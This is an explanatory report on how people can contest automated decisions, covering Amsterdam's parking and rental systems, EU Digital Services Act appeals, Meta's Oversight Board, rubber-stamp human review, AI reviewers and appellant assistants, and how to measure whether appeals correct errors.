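The features depend on work that begins before any software exists. Developers do most of it, with help from the people the system will affect and from outside bodies. The last column gives illustrative examples, which Amsterdam has not necessarily carried out.

| Practice | Stage | What it could mean for camera cars |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in advance | Deciding whether to use the system | Assess the likely harm, and refuse to launch without a working way to contest fines |
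| "Agonistic" development, which treats conflict as useful | Design and choice of training data | Couriers and parents challenge the developers' definition of unloading |
| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Try the software on dirty and foreign plates, and have drivers test the appeal website |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Use and monitoring | Count successful appeals by street and cause, and fix whatever recurs |
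| Risk mitigation | Every stage | Train inspectors, and tell residents what the cameras record |
| Third-party oversight | Every stage | Let an auditor inspect the software, including parts that the supplier keeps secret |

Agonistic development differs most from ordinary consultation. Its supporters expect couriers and city officials to keep disagreeing about what counts as unloading, so they want a lasting procedure for handling the disagreement. A single meeting with residents could easily become what Alfrink and colleagues call "participation theater". Even a lasting procedure may favour the more powerful side, so they recommend methods that make participants aware of the imbalance.

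The review acknowledges its framework's limits. Many of the 19 reviewed papers contained untested proposals, and the review didn't test the framework either. The framework also assumes people have time to intervene, so it probably doesn't cover a person sharing control of a self-driving car. The traveller's assistant poses a similar problem, because it can cancel a non-refundable ticket within seconds.

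### The obstacles that city staff named

For the camera-car study, Alfrink and colleagues made a two-minute film about an imagined car that detects rubbish in the street. In the film, residents feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. Residents then ask for explanations, discuss their concerns with a city representative and get the system changed. Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them about what would prevent the city from working like this.

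They grouped the answers into 13 obstacles. Five concern the public:

- People may lack the knowledge to challenge a system, or not realise that software was involved. Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded what people in the street looked like.
- They need to reach a person who understands the system, ideally through the city's ordinary phone line.
- Their complaints may never reach the developers. Staff could report faults through a system linked to software development, but residents could not.
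- Some people complain more than others.
- The people who join consultations are rarely representative.

Wealthier neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service as a result. A car that detects rubbish everywhere could correct this, but if the city adjusts the car's software whenever someone complains, the same neighbourhoods may regain their advantage. Some of the civil servants therefore didn't want individual reports to change the system directly. Others thought a change was justified if it benefited most residents.

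Three obstacles concern democratic control. Elected politicians often don't understand the software, and the people who build it don't answer to voters. Outside reviewers may also lack expertise, and many investigate only after an incident. Existing complaint and appeal procedures can be slow, stressful and costly. One staff member thought the city was too quick to treat a complainant as a difficult citizen, when ten similar complaints should make it suspect a fault.

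The other five concern the city's organisation: divided departments, gaps in record-keeping and monitoring, staff knowledge, contracts with suppliers, and money. Moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. Contracts typically last three years, so if the city decides halfway through that drivers need a better explanation, it may have to wait for the next tender. One civil servant compared the likely backlog to the one for freedom-of-information requests, where staff were two years behind.

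From these interviews the researchers drew a model with five loops through which a challenge can have an effect. In the parking example they might work like this:

1. A driver appeals, and the city cancels his fine.
2. Drivers take part in developing the software.
3. Residents take part in making parking policy.
4. Developers notice that many successful appeals involve the same misread character, and they correct the software.
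5. Politicians notice that many appeals come from parents outside schools, and they change the rule.

Amsterdam had put most of its effort into the first two. The last two matter most to people who never appeal, because they benefit only if somebody learns from other people's cases. When the software is correctly applying a bad rule, the fifth also has to come before any technical fix. The civil servants also described the reverse problem, in which a new city government changes its policy but nobody routinely updates the software that carried out the old one.

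The interviews are good evidence of how officials saw their own organisation, which they often criticised. They are weaker evidence about the public, since the researchers didn't interview any drivers or residents. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in urban innovation and research, so the sample included few of the people who deal with parking every day.

Good records may help the city as well as the driver. One civil servant described showing a court exactly what a camera car had captured, after which the judge ruled in the city's favour.

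### What designers did with the framework

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) then studied whether professional designers could use these ideas. They turned the features and loops into a large infographic and used it in five workshops at Dutch design agencies, with 18 participants in all. The designers' task was to make a real public system more contestable, and they sketched for about 40 minutes on average.

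Amsterdam had developed the system to find illegal holiday rentals. When residents report a suspicious home, a model trained on past investigations estimates the probability of fraud. A civil servant sees the score and the factors that contributed to it, and decides whether to send inspectors. If they find something, an enforcement lawyer decides whether the owner broke the rules. The city never completed the pilot because of the pandemic and a new permit requirement, so the designers were improving the system without a record of real disputes.

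They produced ten designs. Several let owners correct the data about them or respond to a neighbour's report, and one had inspectors fill in a checklist that the owner could read and dispute on the spot. Some varied the penalty depending on whether the owner had made an honest mistake. Seven included a way to request human intervention.

The designers paid much less attention to learning from appeals. Although the infographic showed monitoring for patterns in disputed decisions, only two of the ten designs included it, and both did so only in part. Amsterdam's own efforts had the same gap. Monitoring is harder to add than an appeal button because an organisation must assign someone to read the appeals and give them the authority to change the system.

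The researchers had hoped that designers would think of public AI as an arena where people argue with those in charge. They judged that only four of the nine main mechanisms in the designs fitted this view. Three others, including the explanations, mostly told people how the system worked without justifying its decisions. The remaining two gave the software more power. In one of them, the city would calculate a fraud-risk score for every resident each year and send it to them. This would give people notice, but it would also put residents whom nobody had reported under suspicion.

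The study doesn't show whether the infographic improved the designs, because every group used it. The first author also ran the workshops and did most of the analysis, and the researchers call the three metaphors their best assumptions about what the designers had in mind. But the annual scores show that experienced designers can propose more surveillance even when they work from a guide to contestability.

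### Requirements for government systems

*Challenging the Machine* addresses the same problem in government. Landau and colleagues based its 17 recommendations on a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it had become to challenge Idaho's decisions about her care after the state began using an automated process to assess need.

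They ask designers to begin with what can go wrong, and they list five sources of error. Suppose a state uses software to set a disabled person's hours of home care:

- The developers trained it on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data.
- The software does not follow the law that governs the benefit.
- The data about this person are wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.
- An official misunderstands the software's recommendation.
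- The software is probabilistic and gets a certain share of cases wrong even when everyone has done their job.

A form for correcting personal data would deal only with the third. For the second, the person or her lawyer needs to compare the software's rules with the statute. In the last case there is no mistake to point to, so she has to be able to present evidence about her own needs.

Landau and colleagues also want agencies to consider not using advanced software at all, and to keep a way of abandoning it if people find they can't contest its decisions. Before launch, an agency should use realistic cases to test whether people can challenge decisions, just as it tests the software's accuracy. Nobody in the trial should end up worse off than under the old system. Low-income people often can't pay a lawyer or take time off work, so agencies should simplify their appeal procedures when they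 automate.

Several recommendations address the contract problems that Amsterdam's staff described. Landau and colleagues recommend that every government contract require contestability as a core feature, and that contractors not be allowed to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. They would extend the requirement to states that run federal programmes and to private systems, such as credit scores, that the government uses in decisions about individuals.

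A system should also be able to reproduce a challenged decision by giving the same output for the same inputs. An agency can do this with a conventional scoring model by keeping each version and its data. This is harder with a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time and which its supplier may update or withdraw. The agency should at least record the model's version, the instructions it was given and its exact output, though it may still be unable to test how a corrected fact would have affected the decision.

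The recommendations were meant to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They don't bind agencies, but US constitutional law still requires notice and a hearing for many of the decisions they cover.

### Making the grounds of a decision open to attack

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know which part of it to attack, and records alone don't show this. In *Beyond Explainability* (2021), Henin and Le Métayer therefore require a justification as well as an explanation. The justification must refer to a norm from outside the system and show that the decision satisfies it. Otherwise, the system's results would be judged by a standard that came from the system itself. For example, a city using a model trained on past fines could "justify" a new fine merely because the driver resembled people it had already fined.

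Suppose a city's rule is to fine anyone who parks in a paid space without paying, unless they are unloading. A driver can argue that he paid, that he was unloading, or that the rule should also exempt parents outside schools. The first two arguments should go to the inspector, and the third to the people who make parking policy.

How to check a system against its norms depends on the software. A programmer may be able to prove that the code never issues a fine within five minutes of a scan. Nobody can prove in this way that a machine-learning model reads every plate correctly, so the city has to measure its error rate. Henin and Le Métayer also built a proof of concept for a credit decision system. Their approach requires someone to write down the norms, which is hardest where the law uses words whose meaning people dispute, such as "reasonable".

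Computational argumentation represents a dispute as arguments that attack one another, and calculates which of them survive. The standard version goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In its most cautious form, the software accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Take three arguments about a parking fine:

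- A: The driver should pay a fine, because the register contains no payment.
- B: He was unloading, so he is exempt. This attacks A.
- C: The photos show a closed van with nobody near it, so he was not unloading. This attacks B.

| Arguments on file | Accepted | Rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | None | Fine |
| A and B | B | A | No fine |
| A, B and C | A and C | B | Fine |

The driver's objection B is enough to cancel the fine until the city replies with C. He can then see that he has to defeat C, perhaps by proving that the photos show someone else's van. If he succeeds, the software removes C, accepts B again and cancels the fine. He doesn't need to understand how the camera reads number plates.

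Someone still has to judge whether the photos show his van, because the calculation can't establish that. The calculation is useful only if the arguments determine the decision. If a neural network makes the decision and another program writes plausible arguments afterwards, the driver could defeat all of them without changing the result.

A system by Freedman and colleagues, *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), avoids this problem. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula then decides whether to accept the claim. Let b be the claim's initial strength, s the strength of one supporting argument and a the strength of one attacking argument. The final strength is:

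- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the support is stronger;
- b − b(a − s) otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that the ride-hailing driver took detours to raise his fares, with b = 0.5. The supporting argument, that three trips were unusually long, has a strength of 0.8, and the attacking argument, that no passenger complained, has a strength of 0.3. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the system accepts the claim because this is above 0.5. The driver then proves that a road was closed the night he made all three trips, and a reviewer lowers the strength of the supporting argument to 0.1. The result falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the system rejects the claim.

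Anyone can check how the driver's evidence changes the outcome, which isn't true when someone simply asks a chatbot to reconsider. In tests on general-knowledge, common-sense and medical claims, the method was about as accurate as other ways of prompting the same models, but these tests did not involve people contesting decisions about themselves. The language model also sets the arguments' initial strengths, and whoever is allowed to change them largely controls the result. Sarra doubts that software could ever settle a challenge alone, because each one depends on the person's particular situation. The method fits his account better if a human reviewer uses it to keep track of the arguments.

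### Results from systems in use

Most of this literature consists of frameworks, interviews and prototypes, so it is more useful for deciding what to build than for predicting how well it will work. Amsterdam's parking website is already in use, but the camera-car study describes its procedure without reporting its results. To judge the site, we would need to know how many drivers with a good case use it, how many of them win, and whether the city then corrects whatever caused their fines.

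Atreja and colleagues (2024) built AppealMod, a system for Reddit that asks banned users for more information before volunteer moderators see their appeals. In a four-month randomised trial, moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals but granted roughly as many as in the control group. The trial did not establish whether the moderators' decisions were correct.

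## Running an appeal: who reviews, how fast and with what power

Amsterdam's parking website deals with one kind of decision in one city, while a large online platform handles appeals over nudity, hate speech, scams and much else, in dozens of languages. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, prescribes the main steps of these platform appeals.

Suppose a nurse in Lyon posts photos on Instagram showing the early signs of breast cancer, and software removes them as nudity. Instagram's rules allow nudity that raises awareness of breast cancer, so she has a good case. The DSA probably wouldn't help the ride-hailing driver, because its appeal rules cover what users post, and his company accuses him of taking detours.

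### From the removal notice to an outside decision

The nurse's appeal begins with a statement of reasons. Under Article 17 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022), Instagram must send her this statement by the time it removes the photos. The statement must give the facts Instagram relied on, the rule it applied and why the photos break that rule. It must also disclose any use of software to find the photos or make the decision, and explain how she can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform makes a post less visible, stops payments or closes an account.

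A platform that removes huge numbers of posts will write most of these statements from templates. "Your photos break our rules on nudity" identifies the rule, but the nurse can't tell from it whether anyone considered the exception for breast cancer. A more specific statement takes more work to write, and spammers can learn from it what to avoid. For spam, the DSA doesn't require a statement when the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial.

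She then has at least six months to complain to Instagram, electronically and free of charge. A person who reported someone else's post can also complain if the platform left it up. Under Article 20, the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to show that the post was allowed. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such test for when a challenge succeeds. Article 20 sets no deadline in days and requires only that the platform act "without undue delay". Small companies are exempt unless their platforms are very large.

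Article 20(6) requires platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and bars them from leaving those decisions to software alone. Most readers would take this to mean that a person looks at each complaint, but a 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, argues that staff may only need to supervise the system as a whole, for instance by checking samples, while software handles individual complaints. The nurse might then never reach a human at Instagram, though having a person look at every complaint would require a very large number of reviewers. The word "supervision" supports the post's looser reading, despite the ban on leaving decisions to software alone, which favours the stricter one.

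If Instagram rejects her complaint, the nurse can take it to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. She can also go there directly, since the article also covers disputes about the original decision. National regulators certify these bodies, and the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, the first certified in July 2024 and the ninth in November 2025. She could choose Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, which accepts disputes over Instagram posts in any EU language, or User Rights in Germany, which handles complaints in French about a platform's own rules.

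The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. The DSA doesn't require Instagram to restore the photos in the meantime. If the nurse's campaign runs in October, she might not win until January, after the campaign has ended.

Instagram pays most of the costs. If the nurse wins, Instagram must pay the body's entire fee and refund her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes Instagram nothing unless the body finds that she manifestly acted in bad faith. The body can charge her a nominal fee at most, and its fees for platforms can't exceed its costs.

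This protects users, but it gives the bodies a reason to please them, because users choose where to take a dispute and the chosen body earns the fee. To counter this, the DSA requires the bodies to be independent of both sides and forbids them to link their members' pay to outcomes. The technology industry association CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) warns that bodies with uneven expertise may decide similar cases differently, because the act requires "necessary" expertise without defining it. The association represents companies that pay the fees, but nine bodies with no common court of appeal above them could well become inconsistent in their decisions.

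The larger weakness is that a dispute body's decisions are not binding. Instagram must engage with the body in good faith, but can then decline to restore the photos. Platforms must publish the share of these decisions they carry out, so routine refusals would be public. The nurse can also go to court at any stage, though most people wouldn't sue over a few photos.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, also created its own appeal body, the Oversight Board. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who documented its creation, records that it was meant from the beginning to hear users' appeals and recommend changes in policy. Users apply to the Board after Meta has rejected their appeal. Rather like a supreme court, the Board picks the cases that raise wider questions and publishes reasoned opinions. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 case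 decisions.

| | Internal complaint | Dispute body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | A certified body that the user chooses | Board members, in cases that the Board selects |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Set by the Board's bylaws |
| Cost to the user | None | None or a nominal fee | None |
| Effect on the post | The platform must reverse an unfounded decision | Not binding | Binding, unless compliance would break the law |
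| Effect on policy | None required | None required | Recommendations that Meta must answer but need not follow |

One of the Board's first cases closely resembled the nurse's. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's photos about breast-cancer symptoms. Instagram restored them after the Board selected the case, and Facebook, as Meta was then called, argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board reviewed the case anyway and recommended better detection and a way to appeal automated nudity removals to a human. Facebook replied that such posts were rare compared with posts that broke the nudity rules, so its software had few examples to learn from. It promised to collect more training data and to use more manual review where it was less sure of the software.

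A dispute body would have had much less influence here, because restoring the photos would have ended the matter. But the Board could ask why the software made the mistake and how many other people it affected. It can also examine arrangements that no ordinary user's appeal would reveal. In December 2022 it criticised cross-check, a programme that gave posts by selected high-profile users extra review before Meta removed them. Lévesque argues in *Analog Privilege* that this is part of a wider pattern in which states and well-known people get human attention while everyone else gets crude automated moderation.

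But the Board can't be a remedy for most people, since the chance that their case will be selected is close to zero. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also objects on principle, arguing that a court-like body can make the way Meta moderates speech more acceptable but cannot justify Meta having that power at all.

### Five choices about the review

Anyone designing an appeal has to settle several questions that the DSA leaves largely open.

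An appeal can go to the person who made the original decision or to a new reviewer. The original decision-maker knows the file and can deal with a missing document in minutes, but also has a reputation to protect. A new reviewer needs more time, because they have to read the case from the beginning. A sensible compromise is to send simple factual corrections back to the original decision-maker and disputes about judgement to a new reviewer. When software made the decision alone, any human reviewer is new to the case but may not be independent of the team that runs the software.

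**Written or oral.** Written appeals are cheap, leave a record and suit people who write well. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court required an oral hearing before a state cut off welfare, partly because many recipients could not write effectively. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court accepted a written procedure for disability benefits, where the evidence is mostly medical reports. The nurse needs no hearing, because the photos and captions contain nearly everything relevant. The driver might need a phone call to explain the closed road and answer questions about it.

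**A fresh decision or a check of the first.** A reviewer who only checks whether the software was right that the photos show a nipple would uphold their removal. A reviewer who decides afresh would consider whether the rules allow the photos, and would restore them because they do. Checking is quicker and more consistent, but it works only if the software applied the right test. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui argue in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. Under that rule, a reviewer would restore the photos if nobody could say which part of the nudity policy they broke. The drawback is that an organisation with poor records would also lose appeals by people who did break its rules.

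Whether a decision stays in force during an appeal should depend on the harm that would follow if each side turned out to be wrong. If Instagram shows the nurse's photos behind a warning screen for a week and she loses, little harm follows. But if a platform restores someone's home address and the poster loses, the damage may be permanent. A single rule for every appeal would work less well. Leaving all decisions in force makes users bear the harm of delay and gives the organisation little reason to hurry, while suspending them all would let scammers keep their posts up simply by appealing.

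Instagram could restore only the nurse's photos, or it could also find and restore other breast-cancer posts that it removed for the same reason. Restoring the other posts would help people who never appealed, but it would also repeat any mistake the reviewer made, and software may match posts that differ in important ways. Under the Board's charter, Meta considers whether it can feasibly apply a ruling to identical content in a parallel context. An organisation could go further and reconsider similar cases, with staff reviewing them before it reverses any.

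Who brings an appeal is also partly a matter of design. The DSA lets a user authorise an organisation to complain for her, and under its preamble platforms should handle such complaints without undue delay. A cancer charity that complained for 40 people would notice a pattern in the decisions sooner than any one of them could. Groups also have more resources than individuals and can keep up the pressure for longer, according to research by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, as reported by Diakopoulos.

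### How people judge appeal designs

Several experiments have tested whether an appeal makes people see automated decisions as fairer. Their results conflict, probably in part because the experiments differed.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all in a large online experiment on social-media moderation. None of the appeal designs made people see the decision as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control. The appeals that participants wrote suggest why. Many disputed the decision itself, but others objected to the aims of moderation, the use of automation or inconsistency across the whole system, which someone reviewing a single post can do little about. In later design workshops, reported in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues,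 2021), participants from communities that moderation had treated badly proposed designs that called for representation, better communication and more compassion.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. The researchers varied four things:

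- Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.
- The bank explained the weight of each factor and what would have changed the result, or explained nothing.
- Software decided alone, or a bank employee stepped in when the software's confidence was low.
- Kim could not contest the decision, could object and add information for the original decision-maker to consider, or could ask a new human to decide again on the same information.

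The option to contest made people see the procedure as fairer. Explanations made them see the information as fairer, and this effect was large (partial η² = 0.22, meaning explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained). The researchers found no evidence that the employee's involvement affected either judgement, or that the size of the stakes mattered.

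Participants could still rate Kim's voice and influence over the outcome low when Kim had a right to appeal. Human involvement may even have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. These last two findings are exploratory, so they are less certain than the main results.

Kim's case differs from a Facebook appeal in ways that could account for the better result. Participants in the no-appeal group read that Kim could not contest the decision "due to time constraints", a weak excuse, so they may have been reacting to the bank's refusal to listen as much as to the value of an appeal. They also judged someone else's loan, and nobody's appeal failed. The experiment had 24 combinations of features with about 11 people in each, so it was better suited to detecting the effect of each feature than to finding which features work well together.

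In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, which are hard to provide together. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso found that the preference for human reviewers was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. They suggest that people expect to be able to influence a human. If so, people want human review partly because they expect a better chance of winning, which isn't the same as a more accurate decision.

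The preference for humans is not universal. In a survey experiment reported in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents chose an algorithm over a human 52.2% of the time, though they were choosing who should make a decision rather than who should review one.

The newest of these experiments again concerns the Amsterdam system for finding illegal holiday rentals. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city used either software alone or software with a human. Participants saw software with a human as more able and more benevolent than software alone. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference, nor did whether its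 data were public. Participants' views of the decision-maker's ability and integrity predicted how fair they found the process.

This differs from the 2023 result, possibly because the bank employee in Kim's case looked only at uncertain cases. But the participants were responding to a description and could not know how carefully the human worked, so an organisation could gain the same trust by mentioning a reviewer who approves everything.

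### How a human review becomes a formality

Even diligent reviewers can fail, because the software has already given an answer, the file contains only the information the software used, and they have other cases waiting.

The evidence that people defer to software is mixed. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which participants received recommendations from an algorithm or from an equally accurate human. When participants had to hand over the decision completely, 66% preferred the algorithm, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They changed the algorithm's recommendations less than the human's, and they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was at its worst.

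*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for the same deference in the Netherlands. Its experiments, with 605 and 904 people, found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. Participants in the second experiment did follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. An appeal reviewer may therefore be most likely to confirm a bad decision when it fits a stereotype about the person it affects.

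Neither experiment involved real appeals, and real offices add time pressure. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The explanations included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. The figure alone doesn't prove that counsellors were deferring to the software, which might have been right nearly every time, but its crude questionnaire makes that seem unlikely.

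Internal records that ProPublica obtained in 2023 showed that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a routine check on common, low-cost tests.

Quotas do the same thing less visibly. A reviewer who must close 400 appeals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. That might be enough time to look at the nurse's photos, but not to read the driver's letter and check whether a road was shut that night, so the reviewer will rely on whatever the screen displays.

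An auditor can look for signs that reviewers lack the information, time or authority to change a decision:

| What to examine | Sign that the review is a formality |
|---|---|
| Time per case | A few seconds, or the same time for a one-line appeal and a ten-page one |
| The reviewer's screen | The software's verdict comes first and the appellant's letter is missing or hidden behind a link |
| Evidence | Reviewers never open or ask for anything that the software did not use |
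| Authority | A reversal needs a manager's approval, but a confirmation doesn't |
| Targets | Reviewers earn credit for closed cases, or lose it for reversals |
| Replies | Appellants receive the same paragraph whatever they argued |
| Planted errors | Reviewers confirm decisions that independent experts know to be wrong |

The last check, in which the auditor slips known wrong decisions into the queue disguised as ordinary appeals, is the most informative. Suppose reviewers reverse 3% of the decisions that people appeal, which might mean that they are careless or that the software is good. The auditor could add 50 wrong decisions to the queue. If the reviewers reverse 45 of them, the low rate is probably due to good software. If they reverse only 4, they are missing most errors, and the low rate isn't evidence that the software is good. The organisation must make sure that the test doesn't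 delay any real person's appeal.

Outsiders assessing an appeals process usually have to start with what the company publishes. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* provides a checklist for whether a company discloses how it reviews appeals, how long reviews take and when it doesn't allow appeals. A company that won't describe its procedure probably doesn't have a good one, but a company that discloses all of this could still review appeals badly.

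### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer may look like an improvement on human reviewers who have 72 seconds and tend to agree with the software. It could read a ten-page appeal in full, apply the same standard at any hour, and answer the nurse while her campaign is still running. Current language models can also consider arguments that the original software could not process. The photo classifier detected a nipple, but a language model could read the caption, find the exception in Instagram's rules and explain why it applies.

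Lyons and colleagues criticised the Australian submissions on AI ethics for assuming that procedures designed to catch human errors would also suit algorithmic ones. A person reviewing a credit score may be poorly placed to find a fault in the model that produced it. But they expected an automated review to attract the same objections as the automated decision, about dignity, fairness and attention to the individual. Someone who complains that no human considered their case is unlikely to be satisfied by an automated review.

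An AI reviewer may also share the first system's mistakes. If both learned from the same past removals, both may tend to classify photos like the nurse's as nudity. A different model helps only to the extent that its errors are different, which the organisation can check by testing it on decisions already known to be wrong.

Diakopoulos goes further and thinks AI systems shouldn't judge challenges to themselves, because those challenges often depend on norms as well as facts. A model can generate arguments for an exception to the nudity rules, but the company has to take responsibility for making one. The objection is strongest for disputes about what the rule should be, and weaker for the nurse, who only wants Instagram to apply its existing rule.

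*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied automated appeals from the perspective of users who had lost posts or accounts connected with activism, sex work, sex education or LGBTQIA+ expression. It found loopholes in the appeals that left room for discrimination. The finding concerns how platforms have used automation, and a better model would not necessarily close the loopholes.

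An organisation could reasonably let AI grant appeals quickly and send any it would reject to a person. The nurse would have her photos back within minutes if the AI granted her appeal, and a person would review it otherwise. This works well when the organisation is the only other party. On a platform, however, another user may have reported the post as harassment, and that user loses if the appeal is granted too easily. Unless having staff check a sample of decisions counts as supervision, the arrangement might also conflict with Article 20(6), which covers decisions in the user's favour too. Colorado's August draft barred software from assisting reviewers, which would have ruled out even a software-generated summary of the file.

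### AI as the appellant's helper

There are fewer objections to using AI to help the person appealing. An assistant can turn a muddled complaint into a clear one, find the relevant rule, list the missing evidence and keep track of the deadline. The nurse, unlike the company, has no software or lawyers to do this. People who write poorly or speak another language probably have the most to gain, since written appeals otherwise favour people who write well.

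Some of the risks are those of any bad legal advice. DoNotPay started as a chatbot for contesting parking fines, and its founder said in 2016 that it had overturned 160,000 of them in London and New York. The company later advertised a "robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Parking fines have a few standard defences and low stakes, but in a benefits appeal an invented fact could lose someone the case or lead to an accusation of fraud. Lévesque also fears a two-tier system in which wealthy people keep their human lawyers and everyone else has to rely on software.

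Volume is a less familiar problem. *AppealMod*, the Reddit system that asked banned users for more information, worked because the extra effort deterred insincere people. In a community of more than 29 million users, moderators saw fewer than 10% of the toxically worded appeals. An assistant that answers the questions for the user removes that deterrent, and it can make an abusive user sound polite. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, but a well-written bad complaint is seldom manifestly unfounded.

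Platforms could ask for evidence that an assistant cannot easily invent, such as a document or the original photo file. They could charge a small deposit, though this would also deter poor people with good cases. Or they could use AI to sort incoming appeals. The nurse's assistant would then be writing for the platform's software, and she would have a new reason to ask whether a person had read her appeal.

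## Measuring whether appeals correct errors

An organisation can review every appeal carefully and still leave most of its mistakes in place, because most people never appeal. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses 10,000 loan applications in a year, and 500 of those refusals are wrong. Of the 500 applicants, 300 notice that something is wrong, 60 of them appeal, and the bank's reviewers overturn 48 of the refusals. The overturn rate on these appeals is 80%, which sounds impressive. But the bank has corrected only 48 of its 500 errors:

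share of errors corrected = share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those overturned

= 300/500 × 60/300 × 48/60 = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

The calculation also helps the bank decide what to improve.

| Change | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 48 (9.6%) |
| Reviewers overturn every wrong refusal that reaches them | 60 (12%) |
| 90% of wrongly refused applicants notice, instead of 60% | 72 (14.4%) |
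| 60% of those who notice appeal, instead of 20% | 144 (28.8%) |

Even perfect reviewers would correct only 12% of the errors. The bank would do better to spend its money on clearer notices and an easier appeal form, though the extra appeals might be harder to prove than the first 60.

The bank's published overturn rate will also differ from the 80% in the calculation, because some people appeal refusals that were correct. If 40 people do so, and reviewers mistakenly give 4 of them a loan, the published rate is 52 reversals in 100 appeals. The bank can count those reversals, but it can't tell from its appeal records that it made 500 errors.

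### What a high overturn rate can mean

Two banks can have the same overturn rate on appeal even if one makes far more mistakes. Suppose each refuses 10,000 applicants, receives 100 appeals and overturns 80 refusals. One bank's software wrongly refuses thousands of people, and the 100 appellants are a fair sample of them. The other bank makes few mistakes, but only applicants with strong evidence appeal.

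A high overturn rate can also be a sign of careful review. A bank whose reviewers uphold every decision the software made will report a rate near zero, and the rate will rise if the bank replaces them with people who read the files. A regulator that punished high overturn rates would therefore give banks a reason to reject valid appeals.

To tell these cases apart, the bank needs to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the original example, 440 of these 9,900 refusals are wrong. If an auditor checks 500 and finds 22 errors, the error rate is 4.4%, with a margin of roughly 1.8 percentage points. That implies about 260 to 610 uncorrected errors among the 9,900. The audit would find far more errors at the bank with terrible software, and very few at the bank where only strong cases are appealed.

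To measure how accurate its reviewers are, the bank needs to plant known errors in the queue or have independent experts re-examine a sample of appeals. An audit of unappealed refusals doesn't test the reviewers. The bank should also record why each refusal was overturned, since a reviewer who reads a new payslip may reverse a decision that was reasonable on the old file. An auditor who reads only the bank's file can't discover that Aisha has paid off her car loan, so the auditor has to contact some of the applicants in the sample.

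### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Nearly all its members need prior authorisation for some care, meaning the insurer must approve it in advance. Insurers use software in some of these decisions, but the published figures don't separate those decisions from the rest.

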